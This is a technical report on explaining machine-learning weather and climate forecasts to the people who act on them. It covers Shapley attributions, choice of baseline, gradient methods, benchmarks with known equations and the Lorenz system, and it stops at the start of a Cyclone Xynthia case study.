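# Explaining machine-learning forecasts to the people who act on them

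## What it means to explain a forecast to the person who acts on it

In machine-learning research, an explanation of a forecast is an account of how a model's output depends on its inputs or internal workings. The methods that produce such accounts are called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Researchers have applied them to models that forecast hail, rainfall, river flow, wildfire and the decline of hospital patients. The usual argument is that people will act better on a forecast if they can see what it is based on. Those people rarely built the model. A duty forecaster decides whether to issue a warning, an emergency manager whether to clear a valley, a grid controller how much generating capacity to hold in reserve, and a nurse whether to call a doctor. In this report, an *operator* is someone who acts on a forecast but did not build the model that produced it.

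### From observations to a warning

Weather forecasting usually starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), computers produce this estimate, called the *analysis*, by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with the latest short-range forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the analysis as the starting state for the next forecast. In numerical weather prediction, a supercomputer then steps that state forward by solving the physical equations for air, moisture and energy. A machine-learning model steps it forward without the equations. Training on decades of past weather adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the weather that followed.

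The Royal Statistical Society reports in *CCTF publish new explainer* that a trained model runs in seconds, while a physical one takes hours. ECMWF has run its own machine-learning system, the AIFS, alongside its physical model since 2025. It is now testing a version that skips the analysis and forecasts directly from the last 30 hours of observations.

Forecasters call the output of either kind of model *guidance*, their word for any model output they consult before issuing a forecast or warning. Met Office meteorologists in Britain refine this guidance and work alongside air traffic control, the highways agency and the armed forces. Operators therefore work at more than one stage between the model and the response to a warning. The duty forecaster sees the guidance and perhaps an explanation of it, while the emergency manager sees the warning and may never learn which model was used. Higgs,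 Jones and colleagues (2026), who review explanation methods for Earth science in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, think decision makers and affected communities are unlikely to engage with maps of input importance at all.

Two kinds of weather model matter here. The first is small and takes measurements of a storm or a patch of sky and returns a single number, such as the probability of large hail. Many users see even these models as black boxes, according to *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II* (2022), which teaches forecasters how to probe them.

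The other kind is global. It takes in the state of the whole atmosphere, with temperature, wind and humidity at many heights on a grid around the Earth, and predicts the same quantities a few hours later, typically six. The model then uses its own output as the next input, so a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps needs forty passes. Higgs and colleagues point out that errors can carry over from one pass to the next and distort the explanation as well as the forecast. A global model also outputs a vast number of values, while most explanation methods need a single one, so somebody must first choose what to explain, such as the average wind speed over one bay on Thursday at noon.

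### Three questions

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a river will flood a town tonight. The operator may ask what the model computed, whether this forecast is likely to be right, and what to do about it. These questions call for different information, but people confuse them because in ordinary speech they are all requests for "the reasons".

Explaining what the model computed means describing its arithmetic. The operator can follow the formula of a very simple model, but for other models XAI methods supply an approximate account. A typical question, from *GeoXplain* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting the global model Aurora, is which input fields influence a forecast of humid air over the Alps and whether the answer changes with height. The answer doesn't depend on whether the air turns out to be humid, so an account of the computation can be perfect even when the forecast is wrong.

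A track record shows whether a forecast is likely to be right, and *verification* establishes that record by comparing past forecasts with what happened. WeatherGenerator's *Forecast Verification for AI models* replaces the popular question of whether we can trust AI models with the more tractable question of how accurate and reliable the forecast is, where, and in which situations. The situation matters a good deal. The RSS explainer reported that a leading physical model could still beat several AI systems on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. By October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) had found the opposite for record-breaking heat, using AI models that issue probabilities. Comparing forecasts with recorded temperatures settled the question, which looking inside the models could not have done.

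Verification also reveals tendencies in a model that an explanation can miss. The RSS describes how the usual scoring penalises a model twice for placing a short, violent rainstorm in the wrong valley, once for rain that did not fall and once for rain that it missed. Training against such a score pushes the model towards forecasting broad, smooth areas of moderate rain. An accurate map of the inputs behind one of these forecasts may not show that the peak is too low. Scores are also a weaker check because developers now train models on the same measures that others later use to judge them. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports that more than 200 specialists who met to discuss the problem wanted additional tools to detect physically inconsistent output.

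An explanation can still indirectly help people judge how reliable a forecast is. If it shows that tonight's 80% depends on a river gauge the operator knows is broken, the operator has good reason to discount the forecast. Experimenters have had to measure whether people manage to do this in practice.

What to do depends on the probability of an event and on its consequences. Suppose flood barriers cost £20,000 to put up and prevent £100,000 of damage if the river floods. On average, putting them up saves money whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 20,000/100,000, or 20%. If there is a care home on the flood plain, the threshold falls well below 20%, even though the model and the weather are the same. This calculation doesn't use the model's internal workings, but it does need a calibrated probability, meaning that floods follow about 20% of the forecasts that give a 20% chance. Justifying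 a warning, as opposed to explaining the model, has to start with such a probability.

### The basic terms

An *interpretable* model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. Higgs and colleagues describe one by Horinouchi and colleagues (2025) that predicts when a tropical cyclone in the western North Pacific will strengthen rapidly. It counts how many of twelve predictors, such as the state of the storm and its surroundings, fall within favourable ranges, so a forecaster can see how much each contributes. A *post hoc* explanation comes from applying a separate method to a trained model, such as changing a neural network's inputs and observing its output. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reason for accepting opaque models, which is that simple ones typically predict less well.

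A *local* explanation covers one forecast, such as why the model gave tonight's storm a 70% chance of hail. A *global* explanation covers the model's general behaviour. One common global method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of a single input among past cases and measures how much worse the forecasts become. If shuffling humidity makes them much worse, the model relies on humidity in general, though it may not have done so for tonight's storm. Higgs and colleagues suggest that a farmer deciding when to plant may want a local explanation, and a government body setting water policy a global one.

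*Sensitivity* is how much the forecast would change if an input changed slightly. *Attribution* divides the forecast among the inputs. If a model forecasts a river rise of 2 cm for every millimetre of rain, its sensitivity to rain is 2 cm per millimetre. On a day when 30 mm will fall, the attribution to rain is 60 cm compared with a dry day, but 40 cm compared with an ordinary day of 10 mm. The input chosen for comparison is the *baseline*. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows that even for the simplest linear model, attribution depends on the baseline and can't be calculated without one. An input's share is its weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline, so the textbook formula, weight times value, assumes a baseline of zero. For neural networks, researchers compute sensitivities from gradients, which need their own formulas.

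*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Suppose a hail model relies mainly on the time of day, because most hail in the training data fell in the afternoon. A map that highlights the core of the storm would look sensible to forecasters but would be unfaithful. A faithful explanation would show that the model relies on the time of day, which would give forecasters reason to distrust it. The usual test changes the inputs ranked as important and checks that the forecast moves more than it does when unimportant ones change. Higgs and colleagues note that this test is awkward for weather because atmospheric quantities vary together, so altering one by itself can produce a physically impossible atmosphere.

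A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the river flooded on 40 of the 50 nights when the flood model gave an 80% chance, the model is calibrated at that level. If it flooded on only 25, an operator should read "80%" as 50%. A single night can't show whether the model is calibrated, because even a calibrated 80% forecast is followed by a dry night one time in five. Classification models generally attach probabilities to their classes, and Higgs and colleagues warn against treating these as calibrated estimates of uncertainty.

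A model that forecast the long-run flood frequency every night would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which nights to put up barriers. Calibration across all nights can also hide differences between seasons. If a model gave an 80% chance of flooding on 50 nights and 40 of them flooded, it would look calibrated, even if floods came on 24 of 25 autumn nights (96%) and 16 of 25 spring nights (64%).

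### The Shapley formula on a flood forecast

The best-known attribution methods go under the name SHAP, and they rest on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In a forecast the inputs take the place of the players. The share of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

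Here *N* is the set of all *d* inputs and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The square bracket is therefore what input *i* adds when it joins the group. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) interpret the fraction as the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* if the inputs arrive one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is the average contribution of *i* over all orders of arrival.

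A toy flood model with two inputs is enough to see it work.

| Rain | River | Forecast probability of flood |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Low | 10% |
| Heavy | Low | 20% |
| Light | High | 30% |
| Heavy | High | 80% |

Tonight the rain is heavy and the river is high, so the model forecasts 80%. For the baseline of light rain and a low river, it forecasts 10%. To divide the 70-point difference between rain and river, we change them from their baseline values to tonight's, one at a time, in both possible orders. If we change rain first, the probability rises from 10% to 20%, and changing the river then raises it to 80%, so rain adds 10 points and the river adds 60. If we change the river first, it adds 20 points and rain adds the remaining 50. Averaged over the two orders, rain contributes (10 + 50)/2 = 30 points and the river contributes (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

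If the rain eased off, the probability in this model would drop from 80% to 30%. An operator who sees "rain: 30 points" may expect it to drop only to 50%. Rain alone adds 10 points and a high river alone adds 20, and the other 40 come from having both together. The formula splits those 40 evenly between rain and river, and the two final shares don't show that they include a joint effect.

In the wet season, when heavy rain is normal, the operator might instead use a day with heavy rain and a low river as the baseline. The model gives 20% for that day, which leaves 60 points to divide. Rain is already at its baseline value, so it gets 0 and the river gets all 60. The model and its 80% forecast are unchanged, and both attributions are correct. The first accounts for the gap between tonight and a quiet dry spell, and the second for the gap between tonight and an ordinary wet day. Sarpong and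 Commey get the same effect from a model that just multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1. The inputs share the credit equally against a baseline of (0, 0), but the second input gets all of it against (1, 0).

Neither division shows whether 80% is calibrated. If the river had flooded on only 25 of the 50 earlier nights with that forecast, the probability would be 30 points too high, but the shares would still be 30 and 40, or 0 and 60, and they would still add up exactly.

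A strong theoretical argument for Shapley's formula is that, once *v* is fixed, it gives the only division that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of games are the sums of the shares in each game. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) observe in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that researchers fix *v* in many ways, with very different results. They conclude that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless as a defence of the method. They also found that some versions give credit to inputs the model does not use.

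One version of the Shapley value is defined in a way that can give credit to an input the model ignores. Take a second flood model that ignores rain and gives 80% when the river is high and 10% when it is low. Suppose that in the records heavy rain and a high river always came together, on half of all days. This version fills in a missing input by averaging over past days that match the inputs already present. With no inputs present, the average output is 45%. Adding heavy rain raises it to 80%, because every matching day has a high river, and adding the river level then changes nothing. In the other order, the river level adds the 35 points and rain adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each input gets 17.5 points. Filling in baseline values instead gives rain zero, but it requires running the model on combinations that the records do not contain, such as heavy rain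 with a low river. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are sure to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which weather variables seldom are. For an operator who wants to know what the model computed, the version that gives rain zero is surely better in this case. Someone studying which measurements carry information about floods might reasonably prefer the other.

For data in tables, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that a neutral baseline rarely exists, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the whole attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues showed how much the choice of baseline matters in a climate problem. They trained a small neural network to take one year's temperature map from a single climate simulation, with 10,512 grid points, and estimate the global mean temperature averaged over a large set of simulations. For the 2022 map,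 the network gave 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. They then explained that output against four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Where the main shares fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | +15.4°C | The belt from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
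| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas receive a large attribution when the baseline is the nineteenth century and almost none when it is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues used two attribution methods, one a form of SHAP, and the two agreed almost perfectly whenever they shared a baseline. The network was small and its task close to linear, so that agreement may not carry over to larger models. Both methods were approximations. The exact formula needs an output for every possible group of inputs, which means 2 to the power *d* outputs for *d* inputs, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 inputs.

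### Where the demand came from

Physical models never faced quite the same demand for explanation, although Higgs and colleagues observe that a modern one is also too complex to follow in detail. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, attribute much of the confidence in physical models to their design, which builds in balances such as the conservation of mass. In a machine-learning model, they write, physical realism is "at best an acquired trait", and they want to know whether such a model gets the right answer for the right reason. Huang and colleagues trace XAI to a 2015 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US military, and credit McGovern and colleagues with bringing it to atmospheric science in 2019, with applications to hail and precipitation. They counted 285 publications that had used it in the Earth sciences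 by the end of 2023. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction* (2024) lists the trust of end users as a motive for using XAI, alongside better models and new scientific findings. Vu (2025), in *From Black Box to Insight*, a study of wildfire prediction, credits SHAP with supporting the decisions of response teams, although SHAP describes what a model computed, not what responders should do. Bröcker and colleagues also cite legal pressure from the European Union's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, and worry that AI models may have to meet a higher standard than physical ones. In a Met Office survey of the public, covered by TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* in August 2026, 11% of people were "very confident" in machine-learning forecasts, against 30% for the established methods.

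## Testing explanation methods on systems whose equations are known

Waiting for the weather shows whether a forecast was right, but not which inputs the model relied on, so it can't confirm an explanation. Earth scientists have mostly judged explanations by eye, trusting a method if its maps highlighted what they expected to see. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, object that a map highlighting a cat's ears doesn't prove that the network recognised the cat by them. The usual test of faithfulness alters the highlighted inputs and ranks the methods against one another, but even the top-ranked method may have missed the inputs that mattered most. Neither test compares an explanation with a correct answer, which researchers can get by working with a system whose equations are known.

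### Benchmarks with a built-in answer

Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each had 458 grid points, and each value was a departure from the seasonal normal. Neighbouring and distant points varied together as they do in real observations. A formula then turned every map into one number, standing for the climate of some region:

$$F(X)=C_1(X_1)+C_2(X_2)+\dots+C_{458}(X_{458})$$

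Each *C* is a bent line with its own slopes that equals zero at the normal temperature. Because the terms are only added together, the contribution of point *i*, measured against a map of normal temperatures, is exactly *C*ᵢ. No contribution has to be divided between inputs, unlike in the toy flood model, where rain and river together added 40 points.

They trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps. On the remaining 100,000, it accounted for slightly more than 99% of the variation in the output, while a linear regression accounted for 65%. They then applied the common explanation methods to the network and compared the resulting maps with the true contributions.

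Several of these methods work from gradients. Write *f* for the single forecast value to explain, *x* for the input and *x*′ for a baseline. *Saliency* is the plain gradient, which is to say the sensitivity:

$$A_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Input times gradient* multiplies that slope by the input's value:

$$A_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Integrated gradients* averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

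$$A_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For example, the output might rise by 3 for the first degree of warming at one grid point and fall by 1 for each degree after that. If the sea there is 2 degrees warmer than normal, the true contribution is 3 − 1 = 2. Saliency gives −1, the slope at 2 degrees. Input times gradient gives 2 × (−1) = −2, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Integrated gradients multiplies the warming by the average slope between 0 and 2 degrees. The slope is 3 over the first degree and −1 over the second, an average of 1, so this method gives the correct answer, 2 × 1 = 2. Saliency correctly shows that a little more warming would lower the output, but its units are output per degree, whereas a contribution has the units of the output.

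Across the test maps, saliency had almost no correlation with the true contributions. Input times gradient and integrated gradients both had average correlations of about 0.8. So did *occlusion*, which sets one input to zero and records the change in output, and the basic form of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. LRP works back from the output one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it fed forward. A popular variant, the α1β0 rule, counts only the positive signals between neurons. It did badly because it gives every input the same sign as the output. On one map, the Atlantic lowered the true output, but the rule showed the whole ocean raising it.

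For a sum of separate terms, integrated gradients and occlusion both recover each *C*ᵢ exactly when the baseline is zero, as the grid-point example shows for one of them. They would have scored 1 instead of 0.8 if the network had learned the formula perfectly. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the network. It matched more than 99% of the variation in the output, but the contributions of individual inputs still differed somewhat from those in the formula. Mamalakis and colleagues expected some gap of this kind and used a million maps to keep it small.

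Their next benchmark, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), used a convolutional network, the kind that detects shapes in images. The network classified pictures by whether square or circular frames covered more area, with just over 99% accuracy. In the true explanation, compared with a blank picture, every pixel of a square frame counts towards "square" and every pixel of a circular one counts against it. A composite form of LRP, which uses different rules in different layers, came closest, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 with the true explanation on the pictures examined in detail. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and a form of SHAP reached only 0.5 to 0.6 because their maps were noisy, and the α1β0 rule reached 0.1 to 0.2.

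In one of their experiments, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that its outputs stayed exactly the same. This changed the pixels inside the frames from 1 to 0. Input times gradient multiplies by the pixel value, so the frames vanished from its map except for their outlines, and the same happened with most forms of LRP. Switching temperatures from kelvin to Celsius can cause the same problem, because input times gradient gives no credit to a temperature of 0°C but may give a great deal to the same temperature written as 273.15 K.

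Mamalakis and colleagues then tested the methods on a network that counts atmospheric rivers, the long narrow bands of water vapour that bring heavy rain to coasts. This network was nearly twice as deep as the one for the frames and was right on 62% of test images. Its maps from saliency, input times gradient and integrated gradients were too noisy to read. The researchers found no method that was best in every case and recommended using several at once.

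A further difficulty with benchmarks that rely on a trained network is that the network may not use all the features that determine the labels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of that network would leave the centre blank, and so would be marked wrong when compared with the designed answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand to count pixels of given colours, so that they knew exactly what it used. A form of SHAP found the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which was an error in the explanation itself.

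An explanation map can disagree with the known equations because it is unfaithful to the network, or because it faithfully describes a network that learned something other than the equations. An operator needs a better explanation method in the first case and a better forecast model in the second, but the map alone doesn't show which case applies.

### Three equations and nine sensitivities

A sum of separate terms is a poor stand-in for the atmosphere, where heat and motion act on each other. Higgs and colleagues used a system in which they do, published by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection in a fluid heated from below:

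$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

Here *x* is the speed at which the fluid turns over, *y* the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *z* the distortion of the vertical temperature profile. With the usual constants (σ = 10, ρ = 28, β = 8/3), the state traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, circling within one lobe for a while before crossing to the other. Two nearby states stay close for some time on the lobes, but between the lobes a tiny difference determines which one comes next.

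The network takes *x*, *y* and *z* and forecasts all three 0.25 time units ahead, which is 25 steps of the numerical solution. Its forecasts account for 99.99% of the variation (R² = 0.9999).

The equations also supply the true sensitivities. Differentiating each rate of change with respect to each variable gives

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix}$$

Following these slopes along the 25 steps gives the *tangent-linear model*, a table of nine numbers that shows how a small change in each input changes each output. This calculation doesn't use the network.

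The state with *x* and *y* at 0 and *z* at 15 is easy to work through by hand. The zeros in *J* then decouple *z* from the other two variables, and *z* decays to about 7.7 after 0.25 time units. A small change in *z* shrinks by the same factor, to roughly half, while a small change in *x* and *y* together can grow more than fivefold. By sensitivity, then, *x* and *y* matter most. Input times gradient multiplies their slopes by zero, so it assigns them zero, and it attributes the full 7.7 in the forecast of *z* to *z* itself. Both results are correct, but a user who saw only one would reach the opposite conclusion about which variables matter from a user who saw only the other.

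Higgs and colleagues tested seven methods, each type against its own physical reference. They compared saliency with the tangent-linear model, input times gradient and LRP with the true slopes multiplied by the state, and integrated gradients and Shapley values with the true slopes averaged along the path from a baseline. The results fell into the same three groups. Methods in the first group measure sensitivity. Those in the second and third attribute the forecast relative to a baseline, which the method fixes in the second group and the user chooses in the third.

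Magnitude correlation compares the sizes of the numbers and ignores their signs. Methods scored 0.86 to 0.99 against their own family's reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 against another family's. The exception was the α1β0 rule of LRP, which scored lower even against its own reference. The share of matching signs separated the families less clearly, at 0.90 to 1.00 for the matching reference and 0.65 to 0.76 for the wrong one. Correlation that counted both size and sign separated them most clearly. By that measure, the sensitivity family had almost no correlation with the family whose baseline the method fixes (−0.08 to 0.02), compared with up to 0.35 when signs were ignored.

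Saliency's near-zero score in the 2021 benchmark came from comparing a sensitivity with an attribution, as Mamalakis and colleagues recognised. The advice to consult several methods also needs qualifying, because two methods from different families can disagree without either being wrong, and two from the same family can agree because they are nearly the same calculation. In networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, the basic form of LRP is mathematically identical to input times gradient, so their agreement is no evidence that either is correct.

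A forecaster deciding where an extra weather balloon would help most needs a sensitivity, while one who wants to know why tonight's forecast differs from an ordinary night's needs an attribution with that ordinary night as its baseline. The display has to state which of the two it shows, and preferably which output it applies to. When Higgs and colleagues added up the sizes of the Shapley values over all three outputs, *y* ranked as the most important input, but the total didn't show that *y* mattered largely through its effect on *z*.

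### Good forecasts from poor sensitivities

Higgs and colleagues found that the network's explanations were least physical where its forecasts were most accurate. Forecast errors were smallest on the calm lobes, but the sensitivities and attributions there departed furthest from their references. In the unstable corridor, the explanations were closer to the references even though the forecasts were worse.

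The reason is that training penalises errors in the forecast but does not directly penalise errors in the slopes. Suppose that on a lobe the true slope is 0.1 and the network has learned −0.1. The sign is wrong, yet a change of one unit in the input throws the forecast off by only 0.2. If the true slope in the corridor is 5 and the network has learned 4.5, the sign is right and the size is nearly right, but the same change throws the forecast off by 0.5. Many wrong sets of slopes therefore forecast well enough on the lobes, and training does little to favour the true set over them. In the corridor, a network that got the dominant slope wrong would make large forecast errors.

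The measurements fit this account. Lopsidedness was calculated for each sampled state as the ratio of the true response's strongest stretching to its weakest. As this ratio rose, explanations from six of the seven methods moved closer to the matching reference, with rank correlations between explanation error and lopsidedness of −0.46 to −0.80. Forecast error rose weakly with the ratio, with a correlation of 0.23. The error measure may explain part of the pattern, because it compares the directions of the two sets of slopes. When one slope is much larger than the rest, getting that one right is nearly enough for a good score.

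If a saliency map differs from the true slopes, the network has learned the wrong slopes, because software computes the network's gradient exactly. With the other families of methods, the error can come from the network, the explanation method, or both.

The corridor also shows a weakness in the common practice of altering the input slightly and giving an explanation method a lower score if its explanation changes much. In a chaotic system, a small change of state can greatly alter the true sensitivities, and Higgs and colleagues warn that an explanation that changes sharply may be more realistic than one that doesn't.

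The Lorenz system has been called a best case. It has three variables and exact equations, and a person can plot all of its states on one page. Nobody has tested whether an operational weather model also forecasts best where its sensitivities are worst.

### One temperature map, three accounts

The choice of baseline also affects explanations for the Lorenz system. When Higgs and colleagues ran integrated gradients with the average state as baseline, the two lobes had roughly similar importance. When they moved the baseline to the far edge of the left lobe, importance fell almost to zero nearby and grew towards the right lobe. They note that an input can look important merely because its value is far from the baseline. When they replaced missing inputs in the Shapley calculation with values from similar real states, the result began to resemble saliency, because the calculation now compared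 the present state with small departures from it.

In climate data, different baselines lead to different physical explanations. For the network described earlier, which estimates global mean temperature from the 2022 map, Mamalakis and colleagues gave a physical interpretation for each baseline.

With a map of zeros as the baseline, the explanation shows which regions account for the planet not being at 0°C. Most of the credit goes to a broad belt, which Mamalakis and colleagues interpret as heat from sunlight and the greenhouse effect. With 1850–1880 as the baseline, the explanation shows which regions reveal the warming since then. The polar regions get almost no credit, although they warmed strongly. A likely reason, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that polar temperatures vary too much from year to year to be a good guide to the global trend. With the simulated year 2025 as the baseline,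 the explanation shows which regions account for 2022 being slightly cooler. The simulation had a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in 2025, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, but the explanation doesn't highlight it. The network had evidently learned to treat that pattern as noise, which is right for its task.

Higgs and colleagues consider each of these baselines physically defensible. The zero map is surely the weakest, since nothing like it occurred in the training data and the network's output for it is an extrapolation. Yet input times gradient uses it by default, unless someone has rescaled the data. If the inputs are departures from the average, zero means an average day, which is often a sensible comparison. The same formula can therefore compare the same weather with a sensible baseline or an odd one, depending on a line of data preparation code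 that the operator never sees.

Realistic endpoints don't fully solve the problem, because integrated gradients follows a straight line between two weather maps, and the blends along the way may be states that the atmosphere could never reach. Some Shapley calculations similarly need combinations that were never recorded. No one has measured how far this distorts explanations of real weather models, but Higgs and colleagues cite synthetic experiments by Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, as an early sign that the effect matters.

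### Four accurate models of convection

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, compared four networks of different design on a fuller version of the physics in the Lorenz study, which had one network. They simulated a layer of fluid between a hot plate below and a cold plate above, on a grid of 128 by 64 points. Warm plumes rise, cool ones sink, and the flow carries both sideways. The networks learned from 50 simulated runs and then forecast 20 new ones. After 100 steps, every network's average error was still below about 12% of the size of the field.

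For the true sensitivities they used an *adjoint*, a companion to the simulation that works backwards from one forecast quantity and calculates how sensitive it is to every input. Because this adjoint came from the same equations and grid as the training data, a disagreement couldn't be put down to two models representing different physics. The quantity was the average temperature in a small box 20 steps ahead. They scored each network's sensitivity map by its cosine similarity to the adjoint's:

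$$C=\frac{\langle \hat g,\,g\rangle}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

Here *ĝ* is the network's map and *g* is the true one. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated patterns score 0. Another measure is the size of the error relative to the size of the true map.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean similarity to true sensitivity | Mean relative error of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
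| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | close to 2 |

A map showing zero sensitivity everywhere would have a relative error of 1. Three of the four networks had a higher average error than that. The Swin Transformer produced the second-best forecasts, but its sensitivities were as poor as those of the least accurate network.

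According to the adjoint, the temperature in the box depends on a long band of fluid some distance away, along the side of a plume that will later drift in. The best network's map reproduced this band, but the Swin Transformer's map had scattered patches of both signs, too strong near the box and almost blank along much of the true path. Anyone using the Swin Transformer's map to decide where to take another measurement would have chosen the wrong place.

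Chen and colleagues tested whether the maps were faithful to the networks by changing the starting state by known amounts and running each network again. The forecasts changed very nearly as the network's own gradients predicted, but the real simulation responded differently to the same changes. The maps were therefore faithful, and the networks had learned the wrong physics. The size of the changes does not explain the difference, because the adjoint's predictions for the simulation stayed accurate over most of the range.

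Weather centres run a forecast many times from slightly different starting states and estimate probabilities from the spread of the results. A network that responds wrongly to small changes will give those runs the wrong spread, so its probabilities could be misleading even if its single forecasts score well. Checking the probabilities against outcomes might reveal the fault, as might choosing a better score. When Chen and colleagues scored the networks on the total heat carried upwards by the fluid, the Swin Transformer eventually fell behind AFNO, which it had beaten on the ordinary measure. But that score could not be used to tell which inputs the network was mishandling.

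The researchers suggest that the designs differed so much because some preserve local paths of influence better than others. They haven't tested this by changing one feature of a network at a time, and the networks also differed in size.

### El Niño without a reference

Most real forecasting problems have no matching adjoint. Chen and colleagues studied one such problem using CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. It takes twelve months of ocean and atmosphere maps as input and forecasts the temperature of a stretch of the equatorial Pacific. They calculated the network's sensitivities for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and looked for other kinds of evidence to support them.

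The patterns held up across events, even with the very strong ones of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16 left out in turn. Changing the inputs moved the forecast by about as much as the gradients predicted. The patterns also made sense to an oceanographer. From about nine months ahead, the forecast responded to warm water in the eastern tropical Pacific, to westerly winds that push more warm water there, and to cool water in the tropical North Atlantic, which earlier research had linked to El Niño.

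These checks don't carry equal weight. Rerunning the network with altered inputs tests whether the explanation is faithful, and in the convection experiment all four networks passed that test, including the two with a similarity of 0.3. Stability across events rules out a fluke, but a network that had consistently learned the wrong physics would also produce stable explanations. Only the match with known precursors helps show whether the network's physics is right, and that match again depends on scientists recognising what they expected to see. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation. For individual storms, researchers can do somewhat better because some physical weather models have adjoints to compare against, although these only approximate the real atmosphere.

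## Cyclone Xynthia: what gradient maps show about global AI weather models

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Researchers have mapped what its winds depended on, once with the adjoint of a physical weather model and once with the gradients of a global AI model. Comparing the maps shows how far the AI model had learned the physics behind the forecast.

### Running a forecast backwards

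Each Xynthia map is for one number in the forecast, the average wind strength over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours ahead. The AI model produces this forecast in six passes of six hours each, so the number's sensitivity to today's weather depends on six sets of slopes, one for each pass. The sensitivity is calculated by multiplying the slopes along each route and adding the results. Suppose that an extra gram of water vapour per kilogram of air west of Portugal lowers the pressure by 0.5 hPa six hours later, and that each hPa drop strengthens the wind in the bay by 2 m/s six hours after that. This route contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s per gram. If the same vapour also adds 0.3 m/s by warming the air, the sensitivity is 1.3 m/s per gram.

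The AI model in the Xynthia study takes in 73 quantities at about a million grid points. Changing each input in turn would take some 75 million forecasts, but working backwards from the forecast gives all 75 million slopes in a single sweep. The slopes for one variable at one height form a map of where the forecast depends on today's atmosphere.

In numerical weather prediction, the adjoint does the same job. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes sensitivity analysis as its principal use. Programmers write an adjoint by hand and must decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) calls this work "tedious and expensive". A neural network consists of layers with known derivatives, so software can apply the chain rule automatically. Developers already use this backward sweep in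 training to work out how to adjust the network's internal numbers. For a sensitivity map, they calculate slopes with respect to the weather instead.

### Two maps of one storm

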